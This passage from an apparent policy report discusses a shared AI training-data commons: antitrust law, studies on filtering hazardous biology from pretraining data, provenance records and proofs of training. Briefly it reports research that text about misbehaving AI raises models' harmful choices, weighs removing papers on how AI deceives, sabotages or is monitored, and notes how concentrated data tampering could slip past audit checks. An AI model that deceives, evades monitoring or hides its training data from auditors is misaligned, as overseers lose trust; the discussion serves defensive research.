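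A broader exemption looks politically unlikely. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes companies' requests to Congress and regulators for protection that would cover a coordinated slowdown. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, has questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for safety regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Most of the Chamber's experts also opposed a formal exemption, and one noted that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. But many wanted guidance from the agencies, which a commons with a narrow list could reasonably request.

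**European Union** law bans agreements that restrict competition, but exempts those that meet four conditions. An agreement has to bring a benefit such as technical progress, give consumers a fair share of it, restrict competition no more than necessary, and leave substantial competition in place. Companies judge for themselves whether their agreement qualifies, but the Commission can offer informal guidance on new questions.

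Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a technical standard normally raises no concern if anyone can help write it, the procedure is transparent, access is on fair terms and nobody has to comply. A voluntary exclusion list could meet all four requirements, but a binding one would fail the last. Its members would then need to show that it met the conditions for an exemption.

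The list should also be a minimum, with members free to remove more. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Developers would be making a similar deal if they agreed not to filter more strictly than the list requires.

Europe's top competition official has argued that competition between AI companies reduces risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. A senior American official said at the same time that enforcers needed to hear more about proposed safety collaborations before judging them. Founders could send enforcers a draft charter. If the authorities objected to a binding list, members could publish a voluntary one and ask lawmakers to make it compulsory. Even the consumers suing over the slowdown say they don't object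 to companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

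## Filtering out hazardous content

An exclusion list is worth the legal trouble only if removing text makes models less dangerous. Researchers have tested this since 2025 by training similar models on filtered and unfiltered text and comparing their knowledge. In small models, filtering works well against specialised knowledge of biology and medicine. It seems to work less well against hacking, and there is little public evidence about the largest models.

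### A two-stage filter, step by step

The most detailed public test comes from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to produce open-weight models that know little about biological weapons. They targeted proxy knowledge, meaning published biology that is fairly harmless in itself but related to what someone making a weapon would need. They did not use real weapons instructions. A public test, WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), measures proxy knowledge. Its developers also supply 24,453 papers that contain such knowledge and 66,360 general biology papers for comparison.

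The first stage uses a keyword list. The researchers used a language model to extract scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary text from 15,231 of the proxy papers, then to confirm in a second pass that each term was relevant to biological risk. They dropped terms that were too common in general biology, which left 6,178. A plain text search flags any document that contains at least two of these terms. The search takes very little compute, and it cleared 91.58% of the pretraining documents.

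The keyword list misses little but flags a lot of harmless text. On a test set that included ordinary web pages, it caught 98% of the proxy documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were proxy documents.

The second stage is a classifier, a small language model that the researchers trained on about 198,000 labelled examples. Almost all the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, so the researchers had another model rewrite many of them as lectures, exams and articles. That helps the classifier recognise the same knowledge in other kinds of writing. The classifier reads only the documents that the keyword list has flagged, estimates the probability that each contains proxy knowledge, and discards those whose probability is above a threshold.

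O'Brien and colleagues set the threshold at 0.0105, so the filter discarded a document even if the classifier gave it little more than a 1% probability of being hazardous. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter removed only 0.94% of pretraining documents. The classifier therefore rated about nine in ten of the documents flagged at the lower threshold as more likely harmless than hazardous.

The researchers' "strong filter" skips the classifier and removes every document that the keyword list flags, which is 8.42% of the pretraining documents. A weaker filter uses both the keyword list and the classifier throughout training. Building and running it took 0.83% as much computing as training the model. The researchers made up for the removed text so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

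### What the filtered models knew

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. A model can score 46% on the original WMDP test's biology questions by always choosing the longest answer, so O'Brien and colleagues used two harder versions. One drops the questions that three other models all guessed correctly from the answer options alone. The other hides the options and checks to which answer the model assigns the highest probability. Random guessing would score about 25% on either version.

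| Filter | Proxy knowledge, options shown | Proxy knowledge, options hidden | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Keyword list only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Keyword list, with the classifier added for the last 50 billion tokens | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Both stages throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the answer options were hidden, but about ten points better than guessing when the options were shown, possibly because the options contain clues. General knowledge scores fell by less than two points. Adding the classifier preserved a little more general knowledge than using the keyword list alone, while barely increasing proxy knowledge.

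The models were weak by current standards because the researchers stopped once the unfiltered one passed 50% on the standard test. The models also had no training in conversation or tool use. The results show that filtering can remove factual knowledge from a small model, but not how much it would hinder a capable agent.

### Further training and supplied text

Anyone can train an open-weight model further, and earlier safeguards usually failed within a few hundred steps (updates of the model's parameters). O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of papers about the removed topics. The filtered models withstood this training more than ten times as long as models with the best post-training safeguards. Even training on ordinary Wikipedia text undid those safeguards, but it didn't change the filtered models' scores.

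In absolute terms, 10,000 training steps is not much. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands. They think good text for such training would be harder to get, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. If they are right, a steward that kept the documents it removed would hold text that attackers would otherwise struggle to get.

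Filtering did not help when the knowledge was in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When they supplied the abstract with the question, both filtered and unfiltered models answered well. A model that can search the web may therefore be able to answer such questions without having learned the material in training.

A post-training method called circuit breaking, which scrambles how a model processes dangerous topics, largely prevented this. But no combination of defences worked when the researchers both trained the model further and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone with a search tool could read the same pages without a model. Their point is reassuring if the model is given a single page, but less so if it is an agent that can read hundreds of papers and combine what it finds.

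### Anthropic's smaller effect

Anthropic published a similar experiment in the same month, August 2025. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their model's score on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on tests of harmless knowledge. They describe this as a reduction of 33%, because they count only the part of the score above the 25% that guessing would earn:

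(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33

The filtered model therefore kept about two thirds of its advantage over guessing, while O'Brien and colleagues' models lost all of theirs when the options were hidden. The studies used different models, subjects and tests, so the difference in results may not be due to the filters alone.

Chen and colleagues also found that an accurate classifier can make a poor filter. The most accurate classifier they compared was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model, with written instructions about what to flag. When they added it as a second check on a smaller classifier's decisions, the resulting filter slightly raised the hazard score. They suspect this happened because they had compared the classifiers on AI-written examples that were too unlike real web pages.

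A steward should therefore test a filter by training models on the filtered data. A training run at the scale of the 6.9-billion-parameter models probably costs tens of thousands of dollars. A commons could afford that before each major release, but few small developers would pay that much just to test a filter.

### Filtering words instead of documents

Documents often mix dangerous and harmless text, so Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens rather than whole documents. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject because they could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities. They wanted the models to learn biology but not medicine.

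The classifier labels each token as medical or not, using the words on both sides to tell a virus in a patient from a virus in a computer. In the milder version of the filter, the model sees the medical tokens but does not learn to predict them. The stricter version also replaces them with a blank marker.

For the same loss of medical knowledge, removing tokens damaged knowledge of biology less than removing whole documents did. The difference grew as models increased in size from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest model trained with the stricter token filter predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the largest model matched an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computing power. If the trend continued, filtering would be most effective on today's leading models, which matter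 most, but they are hundreds of times larger than any model in this experiment.

One worry about filtering is that a model must know a dangerous subject to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model with the strict token filter refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary ones. But the model with the document filter refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

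These results are evidence against an exclusion list made up only of fingerprints. A fingerprint identifies a whole document, so it can't mark three dangerous sentences in a long article. To filter individual sentences, members would have to run a shared classifier on their own text or use pooled text that the steward had already labelled.

### Training against the removed text

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tested a newer method that uses the removed documents in training. They also used medicine as the stand-in and trained models of up to about a billion parameters. They first removed the most medical 20% of the corpus. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on the most medical of the removed documents, which made the model worse at predicting them.

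At the largest size, a model with filtering alone needed 0.10 million tokens of further training on medical papers to match an unfiltered model, while one with the added suppression needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many. At 113 million parameters the ratio was only three, so this method also worked better in larger models. It reduced performance in biology slightly more than filtering alone did.

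Two million tokens is still only a few hundred research papers, which anyone could collect for a subject as public as medicine. Text on dangerous subjects would be harder to find. The method also complicates a commons, because a developer who uses it needs access to the dangerous documents throughout training, and an exclusion list is meant to prevent that access.

### Why Anthropic chose other safeguards

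Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, explained in a 2026 post on X why the company decided that filtering was a poor fit for chemical and biological weapons. He agreed that filtering has one great advantage, which is that nobody can extract dangerous knowledge from a model that lacks it, either with a clever prompt or by stealing the model's weights.

But when Anthropic removed only text directly about such weapons, its models' abilities in those fields fell relatively little. Broader filters gave mixed results. Wei thought further research could improve them, but that they would probably have to remove so much biology and chemistry that the models would be far less useful to scientists. He also expected filtering to become less effective as models learn to do their own research with tools. Anthropic relies instead on classifiers that monitor conversations and block dangerous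 ones, and it can update these whenever someone finds a new way around them.

One of the researchers who had worked on *Deep Ignorance* replied that Wei had given no figures and had left out important details, such as whether Anthropic had used a simple keyword list or several stages of filtering, and whether it had replaced the removed documents with harmless ones on related subjects. In the 6.9-billion-parameter experiments, such replacement had prevented most of the damage to the models' knowledge of ordinary biology. The researcher's main point was that Anthropic can do without filtering because its models stay on servers it controls. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can switch off the monitoring, train away the refusals and use whatever the model learned in pretraining.

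Other evidence is mixed too. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a review by some of the same researchers, cites a study that found filtering ineffective in gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. The review concludes that filtering works best when it removes a whole field of science or engineering, and less well on narrow topics. It also warns that larger models, which learn more from each example, may need more extensive filtering.

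Wei's account is a good reason for Anthropic not to filter broadly, but a weak one for a developer that releases its weights. It also shows why it is difficult to write one list for everybody. Companies with closed models would probably accept a narrow list, which does little, and reject a broad one. A commons could require every member to apply the narrow list, and require the broad one only for models whose weights a member plans to release. The narrow list would still help a closed developer somewhat if somebody stole its model.

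### Kimi K3.1 Pro and hacking

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model. To reduce the model's hacking ability, Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from both its training text and its reinforcement-learning tasks but kept general programming, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, K3.1 Pro solved 81.0% of tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts.

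This comparison provides little evidence about pretraining. Kimi's announcement describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of an earlier model, Kimi K3, so both versions started from the same pretrained model. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot cut the text from mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training. Because Moonshot removed the reinforcement-learning tasks at the same time, nobody can tell how much of the 9.5-point difference came from removing the text.

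*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the older model, K3, solved 33.3% of the tasks. The new training raised that to 90.5% with the security data and 81.0% without it, so about five sixths of the improvement remained when the security data was left out. General training in programming and problem-solving apparently taught the model most of what it needed to find and exploit flaws.

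An expert can point to the papers that describe how a virus spreads between mammals, but skill at hacking grows out of ordinary programming, so no exclusion list could remove it without removing programming as well. A commons should therefore start by filtering hazardous biology and perhaps chemistry, and rely on other safeguards against hacking.

### Text about AI itself

Some safety researchers also want to filter writing about AI. Chen and colleagues suggest removing papers that describe how an AI could deceive people or sabotage their work, because a model trained on them might learn to do so. They did not test the idea.

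In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on corpora containing different amounts of text about AI behaving well or badly, then asked the models how an AI would act in various situations. Adding synthetic documents about misbehaving AI made the models choose harmful actions more often. Adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced the share of harmful choices from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened these effects but did not erase them.

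Removing text about AI helped less than adding good examples. This fits O'Brien and colleagues' distinction between knowledge and propensities. A laboratory technique depends on precise facts found in few documents, so a model not trained on those documents has trouble working it out. Propensities such as rudeness or dishonesty require no special facts. Two other groups found that models trained on text filtered for toxic or harmful content were sometimes easier to push into bad behaviour than models trained on unfiltered text.

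For text about AI, a steward could offer members a collection of examples of good behaviour to add to their training data, which would carry none of the security risks of an exclusion list. The collection should be optional, because deciding what counts as good behaviour gives the steward far more influence than deciding which virology papers are dangerous. Papers on how developers monitor and restrain their models may be an exception where removal makes sense. Wei himself thought the balance might favour filtering them, since few ordinary users need a model that knows such methods, though safety researchers who use models in their work would miss that knowledge.

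### What sharing a filter would add

A developer can apply all these methods alone, so the case for a commons depends on what sharing adds. Sharing would save little computing, because the two-stage filter in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment took less than 1% of the computing used for training. About 70% of the filter's share went into building it, which a commons could do once. The rest went into running it, which every member would have to repeat on its own private text.

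Developers would save more by sharing the expert work. The WMDP materials cover only three subjects, and their hazardous biology papers come from a single database. A filter for web text would need expert-labelled examples from many more kinds of writing and in many languages, which few developers could afford on their own.

**A commons could provide a minimum level of filtering for developers that filter less.** The American company Reflection AI, a member of NVIDIA's Nemotron Coalition, trained its first open-weight model, Beam, on 23.8 trillion tokens. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), its pretraining filter removed duplicates, personal data and sexual content. Reflection leaves filters aimed at individual harms to future models. It later trained Beam to refuse harmful requests, but further training can undo that kind of safeguard. Reflection could have run a ready-made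 biology filter at very little cost.

The report rates the risk from Beam as limited, partly because the model adds no material threat beyond that of comparable open-weight models. Moonshot made a similar argument for K3.1 Pro. Maier reports that the company considered the model's hacking skills acceptable because they were still behind those of closed models that had been public for at least three months. If every developer compares its model with those already available, nobody has a reason to filter first, and the accepted level of risk rises with each release. A shared list could get several developers to filter at the same time, but it wouldn't affect the unfiltered models that people have already downloaded.

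When developers describe their models publicly, they often don't report how much data they filtered or how much computing they used to do it, as Casper and colleagues complain. This makes it hard to tell why one filter works and another does not. To make audits comparable, a steward could train small reference models on filtered and unfiltered versions of each snapshot and publish their scores on one set of hazard tests. Members would run the same tests on their own models before post-training, because training a model to refuse can mask hazardous knowledge. If a member's model scored much higher on the removed topics than expected for its size, auditors would have a reason to check whether the member had put the removed documents back.

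### How an exclusion list could help the wrong people

Fingerprints only partly hide which documents are on an exclusion list, and a shared classifier would reveal more. Anyone with a large web crawl could use the classifier to find the most hazardous pages in it. Anyone with two versions of a corpus could also compare them to find what the steward had removed.

A shorter list would be a more useful guide for somebody trying to build a weapon. If O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list flagged the same share of Common Crawl's August 2026 crawl as of their own corpus, it would flag about 180 million pages, most of them harmless, which would hardly help anybody build one. With the classifier set to a threshold of 0.5, about 20 million pages would remain. A list of the few thousand worst documents would be an excellent guide, so the narrow list that closed developers would find easiest to accept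 would also be the most dangerous if it leaked.

A commons could publish the broad keyword list for anyone to use. It should keep the classifier and the narrow list on its own servers and only answer queries, like the service that checks the Rubin Observatory's alerts. Members with private text would have to trust the steward with any passages they wanted checked. They could share less by running the broad list themselves first and sending only the documents it flagged, which made up about one in twelve in O'Brien and colleagues' corpus.

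### Disputes over dual-use science

A broad keyword list also removes useful science. O'Brien and colleagues' list includes "inactivated vaccine", "coronaviruses" and "GISAID database". Their strong filter removes a document that contains two of the listed terms, so it would exclude a page about how scientists used GISAID to update a vaccine. Doctors and public-health agencies would have good reason to object if several developers all trained their models without such material.

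Experiments could settle some of these disputes. The steward could train one small model with the disputed topic and one without it, then compare their scores on tests of hazards and of useful biology. If removing the topic barely lowered the hazard score, the topic should go back in. This would not work for every topic, because small models may be too weak to show a danger that appears only in large ones. In those cases the experts would have to rely on judgement, and the charter's independent panel would decide appeals.

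As a compromise, the steward could put disputed text in a restricted annex instead of removing it for everyone. The *Deep Ignorance* researcher who replied to Wei proposed something similar for a single company. The company would pretrain one model on filtered text and release a version of it for general use. It would then train a second version on the removed documents and offer it only to users who had registered in advance, such as biologists. More than 99% of users would need only the general version.

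O'Brien and colleagues suggest a simpler arrangement for closed models. A filtered model can still use text in its prompt, so a provider could connect it to a database of dual-use papers when a trusted user asks a question. A commons should try this first, because no model's weights would contain dangerous knowledge that somebody could steal, and the steward could see who had looked up what and withdraw access at any time. A model that looks things up may understand a subject less deeply than one trained on it, which some scientists would find frustrating.

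Whichever version the commons chose, members could not release the weights of a model trained on the annex, for the same reasons that NIH restricted models trained on controlled genomes. National law could also make it hard to share a hacking annex across borders. For example, AsiaOne reports that in October 2026 China proposed export controls on some AI technology for creating malware and finding software flaws.

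### Shared lists of terrorist and child-abuse material

Internet companies already share lists of fingerprints for images and videos they don't want to carry. In 2009 Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA, which gives a picture a fingerprint that still matches after resizing and small edits. Child-protection organisations such as the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain circulate lists of fingerprints of known abuse images, so a company can block a picture without receiving a copy of it.

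The German non-profit LAION has already used such lists to clean a shared training dataset. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, an open collection of links to more than five billion images, included over 1,000 links to known abuse images. Developers had trained image generators on the dataset. LAION withdrew it, compared it with lists from child-protection organisations, and in August 2024 released a new version without 2,236 matching links. The lists already existed when LAION first released the dataset, and using them then would have kept those links out of every copy.

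Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism in 2017. Its members add fingerprints of terrorist material to a shared database, and each decides under its own rules what to do about a match. After the attack on two mosques in Christchurch in 2019, Facebook shared fingerprints for more than 800 visibly different versions of the attacker's video. The database first covered groups on a United Nations sanctions list and later expanded beyond them. Civil-liberties groups have objected that outsiders can't check what it contains.

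The child-abuse lists work well partly because the law defines the material and nobody has a legitimate use for it in a product. Terrorist material is harder to define, since journalists and human-rights investigators may need the same footage, so platforms apply their own rules. Dual-use biology is harder still, because scientists need most of it. AI developers are therefore unlikely to accept a hazard list as readily as internet platforms accepted lists of abuse images. Filtering may also make a developer's model less capable, whereas a platform loses nothing by deleting an illegal picture.

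Text is also harder to fingerprint than video. An edited video still looks like the original, but someone can explain a laboratory method in entirely new words. Fingerprints would catch copies and near-copies of a listed paper but miss a blog post that teaches the same method. A hazard list for text therefore also needs a classifier, which makes more mistakes than fingerprint matching.

### Keeping what the filter removes

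O'Brien and colleagues released their models and much of their data but withheld the documents they had filtered out. A steward would face the same decision at a much larger scale. It would need some of the removed text to test models and to build and correct filters. Developers who want to use Glarou and Jaggi's method would need it too. But the removed text would also save an attacker the laborious work of finding and sorting dangerous papers.

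Much of the risk comes from sorting the documents by danger, because most of them would still be on the public web, mixed with billions of others. The steward should therefore avoid storing them in that order. It could return to the ordinary corpus any documents that the keyword list flagged but the classifier cleared. Of the most dangerous documents, it could keep a small sample for tests and delete the rest, keeping only their fingerprints so that members can still recognise copies. Some errors would then be impossible to reverse, but a wrongly deleted paper usually exists elsewhere.

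Keeping copies in several countries makes ordinary snapshots safer, but each extra copy of the hazardous archive gives thieves another place to steal it from. It would be safer to keep one well-guarded copy at an institution that already handles dangerous biological information. Members could send tests and classifiers there to run on the text without receiving it. Suppression during pretraining requires the developer to feed in removed documents throughout the run, so the steward could support it only for models that members trained on the steward's computers.

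## Recording where data came from and on what terms

Members of a commons would want to check what their rivals train on, and authors would want to know whether their work is in the corpus. Both need a record of where each document came from. Keeping such records is ordinary software work, but proving that a developer trained its model on the recorded documents and nothing else is much harder. Researchers have so far come close only with small models.

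### What a record should hold

The record for one web page, here an invented one, might look like this:

| Item | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Address of a beekeeper's blog post, collected by the steward's crawler | The owner can find the post and ask for its removal |
| Date | 14 August 2026 | Licences and opt-outs change |
| Terms | Open licence, stated by the blog's owner; no opt-out on that date | Members know what they may do with the text |
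| Processing | Text extractor 3.1; email addresses removed; passed hazard filter 12 | Members can find every document that a faulty tool handled |
| Fingerprint | A 64-character code computed from the text | Anyone who has the text can tell whether it has changed |

The terms are the hardest part to record correctly. *The Common Pile v0.1* describes "license laundering", in which someone reposts a copyrighted work under an open licence they had no right to grant. Its researchers left out three well-known sources because they could not be confident that the licences came from the copyright holders. A licence may also cover less than it seems to. Several web corpora carry an open licence that covers the collection but not its pages, and an open licence on a web page may apply only to a photograph on it. The record should therefore include who stated the licence and what it covers.

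Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026) says that opt-outs have no agreed standard and that crawlers ignore existing tools such as robots.txt, a file that lists pages crawlers should avoid. It proposes a common standard and an EU registry. GESAC (2026), which represents European authors' societies, opposes a central registry because it thinks one would add complexity and delay compliance. With or without a registry, a steward can save a copy of each site's robots.txt on the day of the crawl.

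A developer also needs a record of each training run. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists what it should contain, including the versions and fingerprints of the datasets, the rules for sampling from them, the code and the settings. The developer signs this record and ties it to the fingerprint of the finished model, so nobody can attach it to another model.

### How a hash tree works

A cryptographic hash turns a file of any length into a short code, commonly 32 bytes long, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same code. To build a hash tree, the steward hashes every document in a snapshot, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this until one hash, called the root, remains. The steward then publishes the root. Changing even one letter in one document would change the root, so the steward can't secretly alter the snapshot later.

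Suppose a snapshot has four documents, A, B, C and D. To prove that C is among them, a member shows C, the hash of D, and the joint hash of A and B. The checker hashes C, combines the result with the hash of D, combines that with the joint hash of A and B, and compares the outcome with the published root. The checker never sees the text of A, B or D.

Each doubling of the snapshot adds only one hash to the proof. A billion documents need 30 hashes, because 2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion, so the proof takes

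30 × 32 bytes = 960 bytes

plus the document itself. The 2.14 billion pages of Common Crawl's August 2026 crawl would need 31. A rival that already had a copy of D could recognise its hash, so the steward should mix a random number into each document's hash and give that number only to people entitled to see the document.

Authors may want proof that their work is not in a snapshot. If the steward sorts the documents by fingerprint before building the tree, it can prove that a work is absent by showing that the fingerprints just before and after where it would fall are next to each other in the list. An auditor would first have to confirm that the whole list is in order. Like an exclusion list of fingerprints, this method misses near-copies.

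Members could build trees over their private text too. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud suggest in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) that a developer could use one to reveal only the required part of its data to an auditor. A member could give the steward the tree's root before training and open parts of the tree when an auditor asks.

### Proving what went into a model

The root commits a developer to a list of documents, but the developer could still train on other documents. Choi and colleagues call the missing step "proof of training data", in which a developer convinces an auditor that a particular dataset produced a particular model. The auditor could repeat the training run, but that would cost as much as the original.

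Under their cheaper method, the developer hands over its data, its code, and copies of the model saved at intervals during training, called checkpoints. The auditor then relies on the fact that a model is unusually good at predicting text it has just seen. For a document d and a checkpoint W, the auditor computes

M(d, W) = average loss on unseen text − loss on d

In an honest run, M for a document is on average highest at the first checkpoint after the developer says it used that document. Made-up checkpoints don't show this pattern. The method also derives the order of the documents from a hash of the dataset. If a developer later changes one document in its declared list, the order changes completely and no longer fits the checkpoints.

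Choi and colleagues tested this on a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and other models with up to a billion parameters. Their new tests used 1.3% as much computing as training, not counting the stretches of training that the auditor repeats. The tests detected made-up checkpoints and runs spliced together from two models. But an auditor can't test whether a model has memorized documents that nobody has mentioned. Repeating a stretch of training can reveal extra documents in it, but a developer could still hide a modest amount of text in a few stretches. The method also requires the developer to show the auditor everything, and it does not cover reinforcement learning.

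Liu and Sharma's *Training Witnesses* (2026) came closer to what a commons needs. Their software runs alongside the training program and records every update to the model, with a hash of the data and compact fingerprints of the model before and after. Each entry depends on the previous one, so nobody can edit the record later. The software also repeats a random 1% of the updates to check that the declared data produces the recorded change.

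In tests on language models, the software detected nearly every case in which the researchers had added, removed or swapped enough text to poison a model. It slowed the training of models with up to 2 billion parameters by at most 19% and increased memory use by at most 11%. Liu and Sharma describe it as the first system of its kind that is practical to use on language models with a billion parameters.

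They spread the tampering evenly over each run, which a careful cheat would not do. Take the developer that puts 40,000 excluded papers back into its corpus. If each paper has 7,000 tokens and each update uses 16 million, the papers fill only 18 updates. When the software repeats 1% of updates, the probability of catching at least one of the 18 is

1 − 0.99¹⁸ ≈ 17%

To raise this to 95%, the software would have to repeat about 15% of all updates, adding roughly 15% to the computing needed for training. The fast version of the software also relies on a scrambled program on the developer's own machines. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't forge or alter this program, but a company with billions of dollars at stake might manage to do so.

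Zero-knowledge proofs would not need that assumption. They let someone prove a statement mathematically without revealing the private information behind it, such as a model's weights. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), training is much harder to prove than a single answer from a finished model because it runs for a long time, each step builds on the last, and much of it is random. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that took about 15 minutes to prove one training step of an image-recognition network. At that speed, proving the 18,000 steps of the GPT-2 run would take six months, even if its steps were no larger than that network's.

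Liang and colleagues therefore prove a model's test performance, which is easier. The developer commits to a finished model, the auditor then chooses test questions, and the developer proves how well the model did without revealing its weights. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the main operations took 131 seconds. The proof doesn't show what data the model was trained on, but it could let a steward run hazard tests on a private model, and the developer could not switch to a cleaner model after seeing the questions.

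Chips could also help, since NVIDIA's H100 can already produce a signed report about the software it runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a substantial but narrowing gap between this and a system that could resist a government with physical access to the chips.

Even with a perfect proof, a developer could have a model reword the excluded papers and declare the result as synthetic text. The developer's records would be accurate, so auditors would also have to run the steward's hazard classifier on the declared text.

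### The Pile and the Common Pile

EleutherAI, the research group that worked on *Deep Ignorance*, released a corpus called the Pile at the end of 2020. Open Future's *Common Pile and Institutional Books datasets chart two pathways for AI Commons* (2025) recounts that it held 880 gigabytes of text and became a standard resource for training language models. One of its 22 sources was Books3, a collection of pirated books, and pressure from rights holders eventually forced the Pile offline. EleutherAI had disclosed the Pile's contents, which made it easy to challenge. A company that used the same books without disclosing it ran less risk.

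EleutherAI and its partners replaced it in June 2025 with the Common Pile, 8 terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources. More than half of it is code. To find open web pages, the researchers searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for Creative Commons licences, then checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand and kept only those where the licence covered all the content. They picked more than 2,000 YouTube channels by hand, to be sure the speakers owned what they had licensed, and transcribed 470,000 hours of video.

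To test the quality of the Common Pile, its creators trained otherwise identical models of 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens from each of several corpora. The model trained on a filtered version of the Common Pile did better on every test than those trained on three other openly licensed corpora. The model trained on FineWeb, a web corpus that includes copyrighted pages, did best on most tests, but the Common Pile model did best on tests of scientific and academic knowledge.

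The researchers then trained two larger models called Comma, each with 7 billion parameters. The first, trained on a trillion tokens, did better than models of the same size and training budget, such as Meta's Llama 1, on more than half the tests, and was particularly good at programming. It did worse on some tests of everyday situations, possibly because few personal blogs, hobby sites and sports pages have open licences. The second, trained on two trillion tokens, was about as good as Llama 2. Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better on most tests.

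These results suggest that training only on text with clean rights lowers model quality little when training budgets are equal and small. The main drawback is the limited supply of such text. The two-trillion-token run had to repeat some sources up to 16 times, and it was still less than a tenth as long as the pretraining run for Reflection's Beam. The comparison models also date from 2023 and 2024, so the experiments don't show that a developer could match today's leading models on open text alone.

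Open text can also raise legal problems. Open Future cites the lawyer Michael Weinberg, who doubts that developers can meet the requirement to credit authors at this scale. A commons could still use the Common Pile as a core that every member may copy, and keep text with stricter terms separate.

### What disclosure laws leave out

California and the European Union require developers to publish much less than a provenance record. California's law, AB 2013, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" in twelve categories, according to *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026). The categories cover the types of data, any copyrighted or private material, how the developer acquired and cleaned the data, and whether some of it is synthetic.

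The EU's AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content. The European Commission's template for the summary requires developers to name the large public datasets they used and list the web domains they scraped most, which for a large company are the top 10% by volume. Neither the Act nor the template requires developers to list individual documents.

The first summaries under these laws have been vague. OpenAI's summary lists public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers, so a novelist can't learn from it whether the company used her book. The Society of Audiovisual Authors says the EU template is "proving useless". Even so, the AI company xAI sued to stop the California law, arguing that it exposes trade secrets and compels speech. A federal court ruled against xAI in March 2026, and the company is appealing.

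Orr argues that more detailed lists would not solve the problem, because a list of contents does not explain why the developer included them. Outsiders don't know how the leading companies' crawlers find new pages or prioritise them, and such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites. Developers build datasets by trial and error, then write documentation that presents the process as orderly, so readers can't challenge choices they don't know were made.

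He is right about filters. One version of O'Brien and colleagues' filter removed about 8% of documents and another removed less than 1%, yet a developer using either could truthfully write that it "filtered out hazardous biology". A steward should therefore record the thresholds it considered, who chose between them, and why. It could publish most of this, but only vetted experts should see the reasons for putting a particular paper on the exclusion list, because those reasons reveal what makes the paper dangerous.

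But authors often want to know whether a developer used their work, a simple fact that Orr considers insufficient. In November 2026 Szpunar, an adviser to the EU's highest court, gave his opinion on a Hungarian publisher's case against Google. He found nothing to support the assumption that Google had trained its Gemini models on the publisher's articles (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026). Statistical methods may help in such disputes. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that picks out documents a model probably trained on while limiting the share of false matches. The method needs comparison texts that the model has definitely not seen.

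French legislators are considering a bill that would presume AI providers had used cultural works, according to Satellifacts' *PPL Darcos / IA et droit d'auteur* (2026). The French developer Mistral opposes it. GESAC wants a similar presumption across the EU for companies that refuse to cooperate with authors' societies or to give detailed information. Orr notes that copyright lawsuits now give developers a reason to reveal as little as possible. Under a presumption of use, complete records would be developers' best defence, so they would have a reason to keep them.

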